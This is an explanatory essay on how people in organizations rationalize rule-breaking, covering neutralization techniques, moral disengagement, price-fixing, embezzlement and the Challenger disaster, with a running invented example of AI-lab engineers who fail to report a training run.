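# How people in organizations excuse breaking rules, and what belief in an AI race could excuse

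## What a rationalization is, and the excuses people use

A rationalization is a reason that makes breaking a rule look acceptable, to the person who broke it or to others. People who rationalize often still accept the rule. An embezzler can think theft is wrong, and a manager who hides a defect can want every other firm to disclose its own. Each has a reason why his own case is different. Research on these reasons began with white-collar offenders. According to *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018), Edwin Sutherland wrote in 1941 that managers talk themselves into their crimes, and Donald Cressey found in 1953 that embezzlers told themselves they had "only borrowed the money". Psychologists and management researchers later studied the subject under other names.

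In an invented example, an AI company has agreed by contract to report every training run above a set size to a government office. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and its size is the amount of computing it uses. A team starts a run that should stay under the limit, extends it twice because the results are good, and finishes well above it. Nobody files the report. Several of the engineers had argued for the rule, and all of them would be angry to learn that a competitor had left out a run. Yet when a colleague from another department asks about the missing entry, they have many explanations for it.

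Some of their answers will be justifications and some will be excuses. A justification says that the act was right in the circumstances ("reporting it would have exposed a security hole"). An excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full blame for it ("we should have, but nobody told us the deadline"). In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) used this division to sort what they called accounts, which are statements that explain untoward behaviour and bridge the gap between what someone did and what others expected of him. They defined excuses, in a passage quoted by Poulson et al. (2017), as "socially approved vocabularies" for relieving responsibility, so an engineer needs an excuse that his listeners have accepted before, from other people or from themselves. In ordinary speech "excuse" covers justifications too, and this looser use is fine where the difference doesn't affect the point.

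A neutralization is a justification or excuse that lets a person break a rule they still accept. The term comes from the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who argued in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) that such reasons come before the act. Other researchers dispute that timing. "Rationalization" here means the same kind of reason, with no claim about timing, but researchers use the two words in different ways. In *Catching neutralizations*, Hoekstra, Huisman and van der Schee also place neutralization before the act, and they describe rationalization as an attempt to legitimize one's behaviour with seemingly rational explanations. Kaptein and van Helvoort treat the words as synonyms. A related term in psychology is "moral disengagement", Albert Bandura's name for the mental steps by which people stop blaming themselves for harmful conduct.

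None of these words settles whether the reason is a good one. Sykes and Matza set validity aside and asked what an excuse does for the person who uses it. They noted that criminal law itself accepts pleas of necessity, insanity and self-defence, and they described the delinquent's excuses as an unrecognized extension of those pleas, which he finds valid but the court does not. So "I had no choice" can be a sound defence from one person and a neutralization from another. If the team says that the reporting website was down all week, that may be true, and someone who doubts it has to check, not just remark that the story is convenient for the team. Even a true statement can be used to quiet a bad conscience.

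### The five techniques of Sykes and Matza

Sykes and Matza argued against a then-popular theory that young delinquents belong to a subculture that inverts respectable values. They thought the theory conflicted with what people who dealt with delinquents had observed. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame when caught, and they often admire honest people. They distinguish between people they may rob and people they may not, and few can fully escape their families' disapproval. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of this evidence was clinical or impressionistic, and their article is theoretical, with no new data. They explained the observations by arguing that social rules have exceptions, as when killing is forbidden except in combat. A person can therefore stretch the exceptions to cover himself without rejecting the rule, and they described five ways of doing this.

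The first is *denial of responsibility*. It covers much more than claiming that the act was an accident. The delinquent comes to see himself as helplessly pushed into it by unloving parents, bad companions or a slum neighbourhood. At work, people usually blame the boss or the computer system instead. A clerk who backdates invoices says that his manager wanted it done, or that the software refused the true date. The division of labour in a company makes this excuse easy to use, because somebody else was nearly always involved. The team might say that the scheduling software extended the run, and that the compliance department never told them who files the reports.

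With *denial of injury*, the offender admits the act but denies that it hurt anyone. Car theft becomes "borrowing" and vandalism becomes "mischief". Lawyers have long separated acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are only prohibited, and delinquents make a similar distinction. A salesman who books a January order in December can reason that the customer pays the same price either way. Reporting duties are easy to excuse this way because a missing form doesn't hurt anyone right away. A team that didn't file a form about a new AI model might say that the people it was meant for already knew about a smaller version and wouldn't have done anything with the form.

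When the harm is too plain to dispute, people may use *denial of the victim*, admitting the harm but claiming that the injured party deserved it. A boy might steal from a shopkeeper he regards as crooked, or an employee whose firm has refused to pay his overtime might take a laptop home and consider himself repaid. Sykes and Matza also described a second form, which probably matters more in large organizations, in which the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, so the offender is hardly aware of him. The team could use either form. They could say that the government office has no claim on their candour because it leaked the company's last report to a newspaper, or they could think of the office as only an address to which they upload files.

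*Condemnation of the condemners* shifts attention to the critics. The delinquent says that the police are corrupt, teachers have favourites, and the people who object are hypocrites. Sykes and Matza describe this as changing the subject of the conversation. A trader the compliance department has caught over his limit replies that nobody in compliance has ever closed a deal. The team's version is that the officials who chose the threshold have never trained a model. This may well be true, and it could even be a good argument for choosing a different threshold, but it doesn't affect whether the company kept the contract it signed.

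The last excuse is the *appeal to higher loyalties*, in which the offender puts the demands of a small group, such as his friends or his gang, above those of society. He believes in both, so he feels torn between them. For example, a maintenance worker signs off a check that a colleague forgot, because not doing so would get the colleague dismissed. For the team, the loyalty might be to forty co-workers who have spent a year on a release that a reporting query would delay. Later researchers have extended the idea from gangs to causes of any size. The excuses that Kaptein and van Helvoort collected include appeals to the greater good and to maintaining relations with a valuable customer.

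Sykes and Matza thought these techniques often give only partial protection from guilt, because many delinquents still feel guilty when they have to answer for what they did. They also saw delinquents' excuses as extensions of habits of thought found throughout society, which is a large part of why their list has been so easy to apply to office workers.

### Excuses that later researchers added

Sykes and Matza presented their list as tentative, and other researchers have added to it since. Five of the additions are common enough in companies to describe here. Kaptein and van Helvoort trace each of them to earlier studies.

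Necessity is the claim that the circumstances left no acceptable alternative. W. William Minor called it a "defense of necessity" in 1981. In business, people commonly claim they had to choose between two obligations when they had other options or the two did not really conflict. A manager says he had to miss one of two targets because both were due, and leaves out that he could have asked for an extension. The pressure behind such a claim can be real. One example in the collection comes from a marketing officer at a firm where people lost their jobs if they missed their growth targets often enough. The team could say that a report would have frozen the run for two weeks and that the release could not wait that long. Whether that amounts to necessity depends on what the release was for and whether anyone asked the office for a quicker answer.

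People who say "Everybody does it" are using other people's conduct as the standard. Stuart Henry and Roger Eaton called this the claim of normalcy. It can mean that the written rule is no longer the real rule, that keeping it would put an honest firm at a disadvantage, or only that the speaker is no worse than his neighbours. People who ask "Why should I be the first?" are making a similar excuse. They admit that things ought to change but want someone else to begin. The team has heard that two other companies round their figures down, but it has not checked.

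Some people excuse a violation on the grounds that they have done more good than harm, so they are entitled to do some wrong. Carl Klockars named this excuse the metaphor of the ledger in a 1974 book about a professional fence, a dealer in stolen goods. In a variant, the entitlement comes from having suffered, as with the employee who has slaved for the company for years and feels entitled to some of its stationery. Our engineers have filed eleven reports on time, with more detail than the contract requires, and they feel that this one omission hardly matters against that record. The excuse is awkward for a firm that prides itself on its good behaviour, because every year of compliance gives its employees more good conduct to cite.

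Postponement is the excuse that one will comply later. Kaptein and van Helvoort group it with expressions of regret and promises of reform, and they consider it weak because the offender offers only words to make up for the act. That seems right for a theft, but a missed report is somewhat different, because a late report is still worth something and the team may sincerely intend to send one ("we'll put it in with next quarter's"). The excuse is also hard to disprove, because on any given day the team could still send the report later.

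The remaining excuse, "someone else would do it", is the replacement argument that refusing changes nothing because another person would do the same thing. In the form that Kaptein and van Helvoort record, the other person would do it *in a worse way*. With this addition, the speaker moves from claiming that his own part made no difference to offering a justification, that his wrongdoing prevented a greater wrong. The team might say that if they had stopped to report, a rival laboratory would have trained the same model a month later, and with less care. Whether such an argument is ever sound is a separate question from whether people use it as an excuse.

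### How Kaptein and van Helvoort sorted 1,251 excuses

By the 2010s, researchers had named dozens of neutralization techniques, many of them the same technique under different labels. Muel Kaptein and Martien van Helvoort, of the Rotterdam School of Management, tried to organize them into four categories. They reasoned that someone who neutralizes wants to avoid responsibility for a wrongful act, so he must deny either that the act was wrongful or that he was responsible for it. He can deny that it was wrongful by distorting the facts or the norm. He can deny that he was responsible by blaming something outside himself or something within himself.

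The researchers then separately searched the academic and professional literature on deviance, criminology, psychology, business ethics and management for examples, and merged what they found. Grouping similar items left 1,251 different neutralizations. Working separately again, they put each one into a category, then compared results and settled their differences. They went back and forth between the examples and the scheme until they had four categories, each with three techniques, and five subtechniques for each technique, for a total of twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques.

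| Category | Its three techniques | What the speaker has already conceded | What the team might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | Nuancing facts; denying facts; inventing facts | Nothing yet | "It depends how you count. On our figures it was under the line." |
| Negating the norm | Reducing the norm to a matter of fact; appealing to another norm; relativizing the violation | The facts | "It was over the line, but the rule is meant for new models." |
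| Blaming the circumstances | Limited options; limited role; limited choice | The facts, and that the act broke the rule | "We should have reported it. The deadline made it impossible." |
| Hiding behind oneself | Imperfect knowledge; imperfect capabilities; imperfect intentions | Also that circumstances do not explain all of it | "We're engineers. We are hopeless at paperwork." |

Kaptein and van Helvoort order the rows of their model by how much the speaker concedes in using each excuse, and so by how many other excuses he can still fall back on if it fails. Suppose the team begins by saying that the run was under the line. If the colleague produces logs showing that it wasn't, the engineers can still argue that the rule does not cover this sort of run, then that the deadline forced them, and finally that they are bad at forms. After that, they can only admit guilt. A team that begins with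 the deadline gives up the first two excuses, because citing the deadline implies that the run had to be reported.

This order is based on how many other excuses each one leaves available, and has little to do with how convincing an excuse is. The first subtechnique in the model is the claim that there is no such thing as truth. An engineer who tried it on his colleague could still use every other excuse, but he would persuade nobody. Kaptein and van Helvoort accept that people need not start at the top or move down step by step, but they predict that offenders will favour the earlier techniques when they can. They leave it to future research to test this.

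Kaptein and van Helvoort ran one small test of the sorting. They drew thirty of the examples at random, gave nine academics and practitioners short descriptions of the sixty subtechniques, and asked them to place each example. The raters chose the same subtechnique as Kaptein and van Helvoort in 85% of cases and the same technique in 93%. Guessing would match the subtechnique less than 2% of the time, so people who did not write the descriptions can clearly use them. On two of the thirty examples, more than a third of the panel preferred another subtechnique, and Kaptein and van Helvoort revised the model in response. But thirty examples can cover at most half of the sixty subtechniques, and the figures measure agreement with the pair's own sorting. The test also did not examine the order of the rows.

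The claim that the model covers every neutralization identified so far is open to more doubt. Kaptein and van Helvoort placed all the examples they had collected, but they had adjusted the model to fit those same examples. New excuses from actual workplaces would be a fairer test, which they also suggest.

### Why overlapping lists make studies hard to compare

The model is one of many such lists. Peter Schönbach showed 120 students short descriptions of failures, collected the accounts they gave and found nineteen themes. Immo Fritsche worked mostly from theory and arrived at thirteen techniques. Many other studies use the original five. The lists differ in how finely they divide excuses and also put the same sentence in different categories, so one can't simply translate between them.

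Some excuses fit more than one category. Sykes and Matza end their article with five slogans in the same order as their five techniques, and the first, "I didn't mean it", matches denial of responsibility. Kaptein and van Helvoort put the same words under appeals to good intentions, which belong to the category of negating the norm. Two researchers could therefore read the same interview with an engineer, and one would record that he denied responsibility while the other recorded that he denied having done anything deviant. The replacement argument is also hard to place. Kaptein and van Helvoort treat it as a comparison with other people's sins, but it could as easily be a denial of injury, since it implies that the outcome would have been the same. It also resembles what Dennis Thompson called the excuse from null cause, in which a person disclaims responsibility because somebody else's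 later action decides whether his own has any effect. That excuse belongs to the category of blaming the circumstances.

This confusion also makes research findings hard to compare. If one survey finds that employees who deny responsibility break more rules and another finds no such link, the findings may truly conflict, or the surveys may have measured different things under one name. Kaptein and van Helvoort cite a warning from the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes that such overlap may be one reason findings in the field are inconsistent. Some techniques are hard to measure under any name, an objection that Ljubicic (2018) reports from the criminologist Robert Agnew. A researcher who studies a few techniques and leaves out similar ones can also easily attribute an effect to the wrong one. Kaptein and van Helvoort complain that several studies, including one of corporate crime,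 don't account for the techniques they left out. Suppose a questionnaire asked our engineers whether the missing report had hurt anyone, but not what they thought their rivals would have done. Researchers could then attribute to denial of injury an effect that came from the replacement argument.

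## The view that the excuse comes first and makes the violation possible

Sykes and Matza, Cressey and Bandura all thought that people usually have the excuse before they break the rule, and that without it many would keep the rule. A list of excuses doesn't show when people thought of them. An engineer who says that his missing report harmed nobody may have thought so before he decided not to file it, or he may have come up with the excuse when his colleague asked.

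### Why people who accept a rule need a way around it

Sutherland's theory of differential association holds that people learn from others how to commit crimes, along with motives and rationalizations for committing them. Sykes and Matza began by pointing out that researchers had paid much more attention to how this learning happens than to what people learn. The subculture theory gave one answer, that delinquents learn a morality that reverses conventional values. But a boy with such a morality should feel indignant when the police catch him, or even see himself as a martyr. Early Christians and wartime conscientious objectors reacted that way because they thought they were right. The shame that many delinquents feel is hard to explain if they also think they are right.

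They also observed that delinquents admire some honest people, spare some victims and have families who disapprove of delinquency. These observations fit poorly with the idea that delinquents simply reverse society's morality. Delinquents can also get angry when someone accuses their sporting heroes of breaking the law, which would be odd if they admired lawbreaking. Even parents who break the law will probably agree with respectable society that delinquency is wrong.

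That left Sykes and Matza with a question they took from Morris Cohen, "why men violate the laws in which they believe". Their answer relied on the fact that rules have exceptions, or are "qualified guides for action", as they put it. Many people who defend private property, for example, would still think it right to take scarce goods and share them out when others badly need them. Without noticing, the delinquent stretches such exceptions, including those in criminal law, to cover his own acts.

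Sykes and Matza thought there was also reason to believe that excuses "precede deviant behavior and make deviant behavior possible", though they acknowledged that people usually describe them as following the act and protecting the offender from blame. Disapproval normally restrains people, whether it is their own or comes from people they care about. If a person already has an answer to it, the disapproval is "neutralized, turned back, or deflected in advance", and he can break the rule without much damage to his opinion of himself.

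This last step has less support than the others. The observations about guilt and spared victims, if accurate, are a good reason to think that delinquents accept the rules. But a boy who accepted the rule, broke it on impulse and made up an excuse that evening would feel the same guilt and admire the same honest people. Sykes and Matza therefore needed separate evidence that the excuse came first, and they described the existing research as "scattered and fragmentary". They cited Cressey's study of embezzlers, among other work.

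### What embezzlers told themselves

Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, asked what a trusted person has to learn before he can become an embezzler. He drew on long interviews with about 125 men in prisons in Illinois, California and Indiana. Each had accepted a position of trust in good faith and then committed a crime in that position, usually by taking money. Cressey's book on these men, *Other People's Money*, followed in 1953.

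One requirement was technical skill, but this could not explain why some people stole and others didn't. All but one of the prisoners said anyone in their job could have done the same just as easily. An accountant explained that he had learned his methods at school, because students have to know how embezzlers work to catch them.

The other requirement was what Cressey called a verbalization, words that let a person keep seeing himself as trustworthy while he uses other people's money. The best-known example is "borrowing". Some of the men had "borrowed" for a long time, believed they had never taken more than their own resources could cover, and did not regard themselves as criminals. Independent businessmen who had used customers' deposits thought this was close to normal business practice.

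Cressey concluded that people violate a trust only when they apply such words to their own conduct. He also wrote that "the absence of such learning will prohibit trust violation". Sykes and Matza later made a weaker claim. They thought neutralizations lay behind a large share of delinquency, but allowed that some delinquents are so isolated from law-abiding people that they need no excuse.

Cressey asked the prisoners in at least four different ways where they had found their excuses, and in at least 80% of cases neither he nor the prisoner could identify a particular source. The prisoners mentioned general ideas they had come across at some point in their lives. Cressey's example was the idea that cheating a large, impersonal corporation is not completely criminal. He also quoted the anthropologist Robert Lowie on Burmese fishermen, whose Buddhism forbids them to kill animals. The fishermen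 said they only put the fish on the bank to dry after its long soaking, and that it was the fish's own fault if it was foolish enough to die there.

If excuses are this common, an embezzler probably knew several before he started the job and didn't need anyone to teach him one. But honest cashiers know them too, so Cressey's claim depends on whether the embezzler applied one to himself before he took the money.

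The interviews are weak evidence on that point. Cressey interviewed only prisoners, who were recalling their crimes after being convicted. He had no comparison group of cashiers who had thought about borrowing money and left it alone. He did ask some prisoners why they had not violated their trust earlier, a clever question because it compares a man with himself before he had the excuse. But the answer depends on the man's memory, and he has had good reason since then to remember himself as a borrower rather than a thief.

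Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated the study with 25 men in federal prisons. They found strong evidence for verbalizations but much less for another part of Cressey's theory, that embezzlers have a problem they feel unable to share with anyone. About half of the men mentioned no such problem. So the part of the theory about excuses has held up best. But the new evidence has the same weakness as the old, because these men were also explaining themselves from prison.

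### How people switch off self-blame

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, described the mental process in more detail. People compare what they do with their own standards. They expect to think badly of themselves if they fall short, and this expectation restrains them before they act. But the restraint works only when something activates it, and people have many ways to prevent that, so two people with the same standards can behave very differently. Like Sykes and Matza, Bandura put the excuse before the act, writing that people do not usually do harm "until they have justified to themselves the morality of their actions".

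He sorted the ways of doing this by whether a person changes his mind about the act, his own part in it, its effects or the people it harms. Several closely match the five techniques.

| What the person sees differently | Bandura's mechanism | Nearest technique in Sykes and Matza |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification: it serves a worthy purpose | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling: it has a harmless name | Denial of injury, as when car theft becomes "borrowing" |
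| The act | Advantageous comparison: something else is worse | No close match |
| His own part | Displacement of responsibility: an authority wanted it | Denial of responsibility |
| His own part | Diffusion of responsibility: many people had a share in it | Denial of responsibility |
| The effects | Disregarding or distorting the consequences | Denial of injury |
| The people harmed | Dehumanization: they are less than human | Denial of the victim |
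| The people harmed | Attribution of blame: they brought it on themselves | Denial of the victim |

The two lists don't match exactly. Condemnation of the condemners has no row of its own, although excusing a politician by listing his rivals' offences comes close to it. Bandura also counted blaming the circumstances as attribution of blame, while Sykes and Matza would call it denial of responsibility.

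Most of Bandura's examples come from war, terrorism and executions, but some of the mechanisms are easy to recognize in an office. When a company divides a harmful task into small jobs, each employee can concentrate on doing his own efficiently. Superiors can avoid asking questions whose answers they don't want. Bandura thought the three ways of reinterpreting the act were the most powerful in combination, because someone who believes he is serving a good cause can take pride in what he would otherwise condemn.

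Bandura was especially suspicious of the claim that one's own harmful act will prevent a greater harm by an opponent. To believe it, people first have to decide that peaceful options would fail, and then estimate what the opponent would do, which is hard to know. He added that people who already prefer violence tend to judge the threat as more serious, so their preference can influence the estimate that is supposed to justify it.

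Bandura also had experimental evidence, which Cressey lacked. In a 1975 experiment with Underwood and Fromson, participants supervised a group of problem solvers and punished poor performance with electric shocks. No one actually received the shocks, but the participants did not know that. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others, and also when the researchers had described the problem solvers in dehumanizing terms. The effect was much larger when both conditions were present than when only one was.

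Here the researchers set up the conditions before anyone behaved badly, so the order is clear. But they changed the participants' situation and did not give them an excuse. Participants who excused the punishments were also harsher than those who disapproved of them, but either the excuse led to the harshness or harsh people needed an excuse. A finding by Diener and colleagues, also from 1975, supports the theory more directly. Bandura reports that in their study, people behaved much more cruelly when an assault had a sanitized name than when it was called aggression.

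When people repeat a violation, it is harder to establish whether the excuse came first, because an excuse they think of after the first occasion is already there before the second. According to Bandura, people begin with something mild that makes them uncomfortable, and the discomfort fades as they repeat it. His example is a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in the gas chamber and took part in 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but in the end it was "just another job".

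### Price-fixing as an ordinary way of doing business

Gilbert Geis applied these ideas to one of the largest price-fixing cases in American history. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, and in February 1961 executives from the heavy electrical equipment industry appeared in federal court in Philadelphia for doing so. According to TIME's *Corporations*, the conspiracy had covered some $7 billion of sales over seven years. The judge fined 29 companies a total of $1,787,000 and, TIME reported, imposed more jail terms than in any previous antitrust case.

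The defendants were people one would expect to accept the law. Geis noted in *White Collar Crime* that they included vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, several deacons or vestrymen, a hospital board member and an organizer of the local little league. The government had charged them with not competing, and a lawyer for one vice-president told the judge that these men "are not grasping, greedy, cutthroat competitors".

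Geis took most of his material from the Senate hearings that followed, and he cited Cressey as well as Sykes and Matza. George Burens, a former vice-president of General Electric, testified at those hearings that a more senior executive had told him the only way to operate that part of the business was to meet competitors and set prices. A manager who hears this from his superior when he starts a job has a justification before he goes to his first meeting. Geis also recorded a remark that a Supreme Court justice attributed to an executive: "It is the only way business can be run. It's free enterprise." The justice repeated it in a speech six months after the sentencing, so it is poor evidence of what anyone thought at the time.

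Other testimony fits the theory less well. L. B. Gezon, a former marketing manager at General Electric, told the senators that he had not expected to get caught and had gone to great lengths to hide what he was doing. TIME concluded from his testimony and that of nine other witnesses that the executives had been afraid of getting caught, not of doing wrong. If that is right, they had little guilt to neutralize, and better policing would have been more likely to stop them than the loss of an excuse. But a manager who believes that his meetings hurt nobody may still hide them because he knows a prosecutor would disagree.

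It was also hard to tell who was making excuses. TIME's *Government* reported that a witness named Smith said he believed his superior, Vinson, knew about the meetings with competitors. Vinson said he had known of only one, a purely social meeting with Westinghouse. Smith was either describing how his company worked or, if Vinson was right, shifting the blame to his superior. Bandura's theory allows for both, because superiors who want something done may also take care not to hear about it.

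*Denying the guilty mind* (Benson, 1985) reports similar explanations from four people convicted of antitrust offences in the building industry. "It was a way of doing business before we even got into the business," said one, who compared it to brushing his teeth. In the practice they described, a customer asks for a bid from a builder who has enough work and doesn't want the job. The builder doesn't want to offend the customer, but a proper bid is expensive to prepare, so he phones a competitor and asks for a price to put down. The offenders considered this harmless and called it a technical violation. They said they were trying to keep their name in front of the customer, not to raise prices.

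The customer thinks he has received two independent bids. Economists cannot always tell whether he also pays more. A working paper from the FTC, the American competition regulator, cites one study of the electrical conspiracy that found that price-fixing meetings had no significant effect on turbine prices. In a later simulation, the same researcher found that the conspiracy had raised those prices by about nine percent. A price-fixer who denies injury may therefore have some evidence on his side, but he has still deprived the customer of the competition he asked for.

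Benson thought that the builders were following two sets of rules. The law regulates how a company may make money, but trying to survive and make a profit is part of what it means to be in business. When the two conflict, the second set can seem more basic. He compared this to a basketball player who deliberately fouls an opponent to stop a sure basket. The player accepts the rule against fouling, but he puts winning first. The comparison helps explain why price-fixers could see themselves as good businessmen, but it leaves out an important difference. The player fouls in front of the referee and his opponent gets free throws, while the builder hopes that nobody will find out.

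### Why the excuses differ from one offence to another

Sykes and Matza suggested that some techniques suit certain offences better than others, and Benson's other interviews support this. Hardly any of the offenders he interviewed called themselves criminals, but they avoided the word in different ways.

The six tax offenders usually blamed mistakes or bad record-keeping. Within moments, one said both that 95% of people cheat on their taxes and that he had not cheated but just hadn't known how to report the money. Another had paid his employees in cash, partly to save them tax, and presented this as kindness. None of them questioned the tax laws, which is what Sykes and Matza would expect.

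The four people who had violated financial trust, three bank officers and a union official, admitted their guilt much more directly. Benson sums up their position as "What I did was wrong, was criminal, and I knew it was." Nobody can embezzle by accident or claim that it was good for the bank, so they talked about unhappy marriages and debts, and said that the crime was out of character. One added that if he had a truly criminal mind, he could have stolen far more.

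Seven of the ten people convicted of fraud or false statements said they were innocent. They admitted that a fraud had taken place but blamed their associates. Benson argues that this is because fraud requires an intention to mislead, and it is difficult to mislead someone by mistake or for their own good. A person who admits taking part therefore has little defence left, but if the scheme had several participants, he can blame the others.

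Two of Benson's four trust violators fitted Cressey's description of people who use their position to solve a financial problem. But they said they had known that what they were doing was criminal, which is hard to reconcile with Cressey's claim that everyone who embezzles must first call it something else. Perhaps their troubles at home excused the crime in their own minds at the time, as the word "borrowing" did for Cressey's prisoners. A bank officer may also have called it borrowing when he took the money and learned to call it a crime before Benson met him.

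Benson himself explained the offenders' accounts by what happens after the offence. He saw prosecution as a "degradation ceremony", Harold Garfinkel's term for a public process that lowers someone's status, in this case by turning a respectable person into a criminal. He saw the accounts as attempts to resist this. Decades later, according to TSPR's *White Collar Criminals Deny Guilt* (2005), Benson said that white-collar offenders almost always gave him a long explanation of why no crime had occurred, whereas many street criminals admitted breaking the law and argued that they had to. His interviews are good evidence of which excuses an offence allows, but they can't establish that the offenders had those excuses in mind beforehand.

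### What should happen when people lack the excuse

If the excuse makes the violation possible, some people who can't find an excuse won't break the rule. In Cressey's version, nobody would embezzle without a suitable excuse. Sykes and Matza's version implies only that there would be fewer violations without excuses, which is easier to believe.

Even then, the effect of taking away an excuse would depend on the person. Someone who thinks the rule is wrong doesn't need an excuse to break it, and someone who only worries about getting caught will go ahead if he thinks he is safe. A person who loses one excuse may also have another, though Benson's interviews suggest that the offence limits which excuses he can use. A bank officer, for example, can't plausibly say he embezzled by accident. Taking away excuses should therefore work best where people accept the rule and the offence leaves them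 few other excuses.

The AI team from the earlier example could be in such a position. Suppose its contract had said plainly that an extended run counts towards the limit, named the engineer who must file the report, and promised that work could continue while the office read it. An engineer who wanted to extend the run could no longer tell himself that the rule was for new models, that filing was someone else's job or that a report would delay the release. If Sykes and Matza are right, some engineers would file a report they would otherwise have skipped. If people only make up excuses afterwards, the new wording would change what the engineers tell their colleague, but taking away those excuses would not produce more reports.

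A rise in reporting would not prove that the excuse had made the violations possible, because a clearer contract also makes a breach easier to detect and punish. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to remove the excuse while keeping the risk of punishment the same. The researcher would also need to ask the engineers for their views before the run goes over the limit, because by the time anyone notices a missing report, the engineers already have a violation to explain.

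## The view that organizations make violations ordinary

Many people who break a rule at work joined a company whose staff already broke it, and they learned the practice and the reasons for it together. Sykes and Matza, Cressey and Bandura mostly explained how one person comes to break a rule he accepts. Management researchers and sociologists have also tried to explain how a whole department can break a rule for years, even after the people who started the practice have left. They call this process normalization. A wrongful or risky practice becomes routine in an organization, and people there stop noticing that it is wrong or risky.

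### How a first violation becomes routine

Ashforth and Anand (2003) proposed in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* that three processes keep corruption going and strengthen one another. They defined corruption as the misuse of authority for the benefit of a person, a unit or the whole organization, so a sales department that deceives customers for the company's sake is corrupt even if nobody in it takes a bribe. They wanted to know how morally upright people can routinely do such things without feeling any conflict. "In most instances, the behavior creeps up on people," Anand said in *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas news item about the research.

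The process starts with one corrupt decision, made by the organization's leaders according to *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?* (Aizawa, 2019). The organization then builds the decision into its structures and procedures, which Ashforth and Anand called institutionalization. Suppose that the AI team from the earlier example leaves out its first report because a release is late. For the next run, an engineer copies the old spreadsheet, which has no row for extensions. Later somebody writes a script to fill in the spreadsheet. A year later, the team breaks its contract every time the script runs, without anyone deciding to. Ashforth and Anand thought that routine "blunts awareness that a moral issue is at stake" (quoted in Jenkins and Delbridge, 2017, *Trusted to Deceive*).

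Rationalization is how members justify the violations to themselves and each other. They mostly use the familiar excuses, but Ashforth and Anand considered these especially powerful when a group shares them. An engineer who came up with "the rule is for new models" on his own might doubt it by the next morning, but if he has heard it from four colleagues he respects, he is more likely to take it for the normal reading of the contract.

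Socialization teaches newcomers to carry out the practice and to accept it. Existing staff befriend them and encourage them to see things as the group does. Researchers have called such a group a "social cocoon". The newcomers then do the work themselves and explain it to the next people who join, so the practice can survive a complete change of staff. The engineer who left out the first report came up with an excuse afterward, but a newcomer can hear that excuse before her first violation, which could make the violation easier.

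Ashforth and Anand built the model from earlier research and did not test it on new data. Well-known scandals are also a biased sample, because they come from organizations where the first violation spread. Many other violations presumably end when someone objects or the person responsible leaves, and the model does little to predict which ones will spread.

### How a newcomer comes to take part

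In *Business as usual*, Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004) noted that the frauds at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, three large companies that collapsed after accounting scandals, mostly needed the knowing cooperation of many employees. These employees were often people who gave to charity, cared for their children and were respected in their communities. *Business as usual* described three ways a group can bring such people to take part: co-optation, incrementalism (small steps) and compromise.

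Suppose a new engineer joins the AI team. She has read the contract and thinks that the reporting rule is sensible.

In co-optation, rewards change how a newcomer sees the practice. Her team gets a bonus if the release is on time, and when a run finishes without interruption, she can use the spare computing time for her own experiment. Nobody offers her money to hide a run. In her second month, someone asks her whether extending a run makes it a new run under the contract. The wording is unclear, and she is unsure. She chooses the answer that lets her experiment go ahead over the one that would stop the work for two weeks. As far as she can tell, she has only interpreted a badly written clause.

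Small steps work differently, because each request is only slightly worse than the one before. First a colleague asks her to leave the end date blank until a run has finished, which is harmless. A month later, she enters an extension as a separate run, which puts both parts under the limit. Then she leaves out a run that the team has labelled a test. If someone had asked her to do that on her first day, she would probably have refused. Now she can't easily object without admitting that the previous entry was wrong too.

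Through compromise, she ends up breaking the rule while trying to solve a problem. She has promised the government office its quarterly figures by Friday. The team leader doesn't want a query during the release, and the security staff don't want to describe the new model until they have fixed a flaw in it. She suggests sending the other figures on time and holding back those for this run, if the leader agrees to ask the office for a clearer rule. Everyone gives something up and she keeps her promise about Friday, but the office doesn't learn about the run.

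The route probably affects what she will say if somebody asks about the missing entry. After co-optation, she may sincerely reply that the run didn't count, which is a justification. After the compromise, she knows that it counted, so she is more likely to offer an excuse, such as having had a difficult week. In a real company the routes would overlap, and she might not be able to say which one she had taken.

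### The Challenger launch and a violation nobody saw

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol made for NASA. Each joint had two rubber rings to seal it, a primary and a backup. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying. This history can make it look as if managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

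The American sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with a similar suspicion but gave it up. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used NASA's records and interviews to trace what engineers thought about the rings throughout the shuttle programme. They had designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. Their tests indicated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal the joint, and the backup ring gave them more confidence. They concluded that the risk was acceptable and reported it through the usual reviews before the next flight.

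From then on, engineers treated some erosion as normal. Similar damage after later flights did not alarm them much, because it matched what they had already analysed and accepted. In 1985 they found worse damage. Gas had got past a primary ring during a launch in cold weather, and on another flight the damage reached a backup ring. They analysed these cases too and again found grounds to continue. Each time they accepted a wider range of damage, although no single decision looked reckless to the people making it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's managers had also waived some formal requirements. This looked like rule-breaking to outsiders, but the managers had followed NASA's own procedures, which allowed such waivers.

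Vaughan, like Ashforth and Anand, describes people who stop noticing a problem, but the two accounts differ on where it begins. Ashforth and Anand start with a corrupt act, and the people involved need reasons that make it acceptable. On Vaughan's account, nobody needed an excuse, because nobody saw a violation. "The ring will still seal" was an engineering judgement backed by test results. It was disastrously wrong, but the engineers weren't using it to get around a rule.

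One way to tell the two situations apart is to look for concealment. The electrical executives hid their price-fixing meetings, while the shuttle engineers presented the damaged rings to reviewers whose job was to find faults in their reasoning. People who openly report their actions to those who could stop them probably don't think they have anything to excuse.

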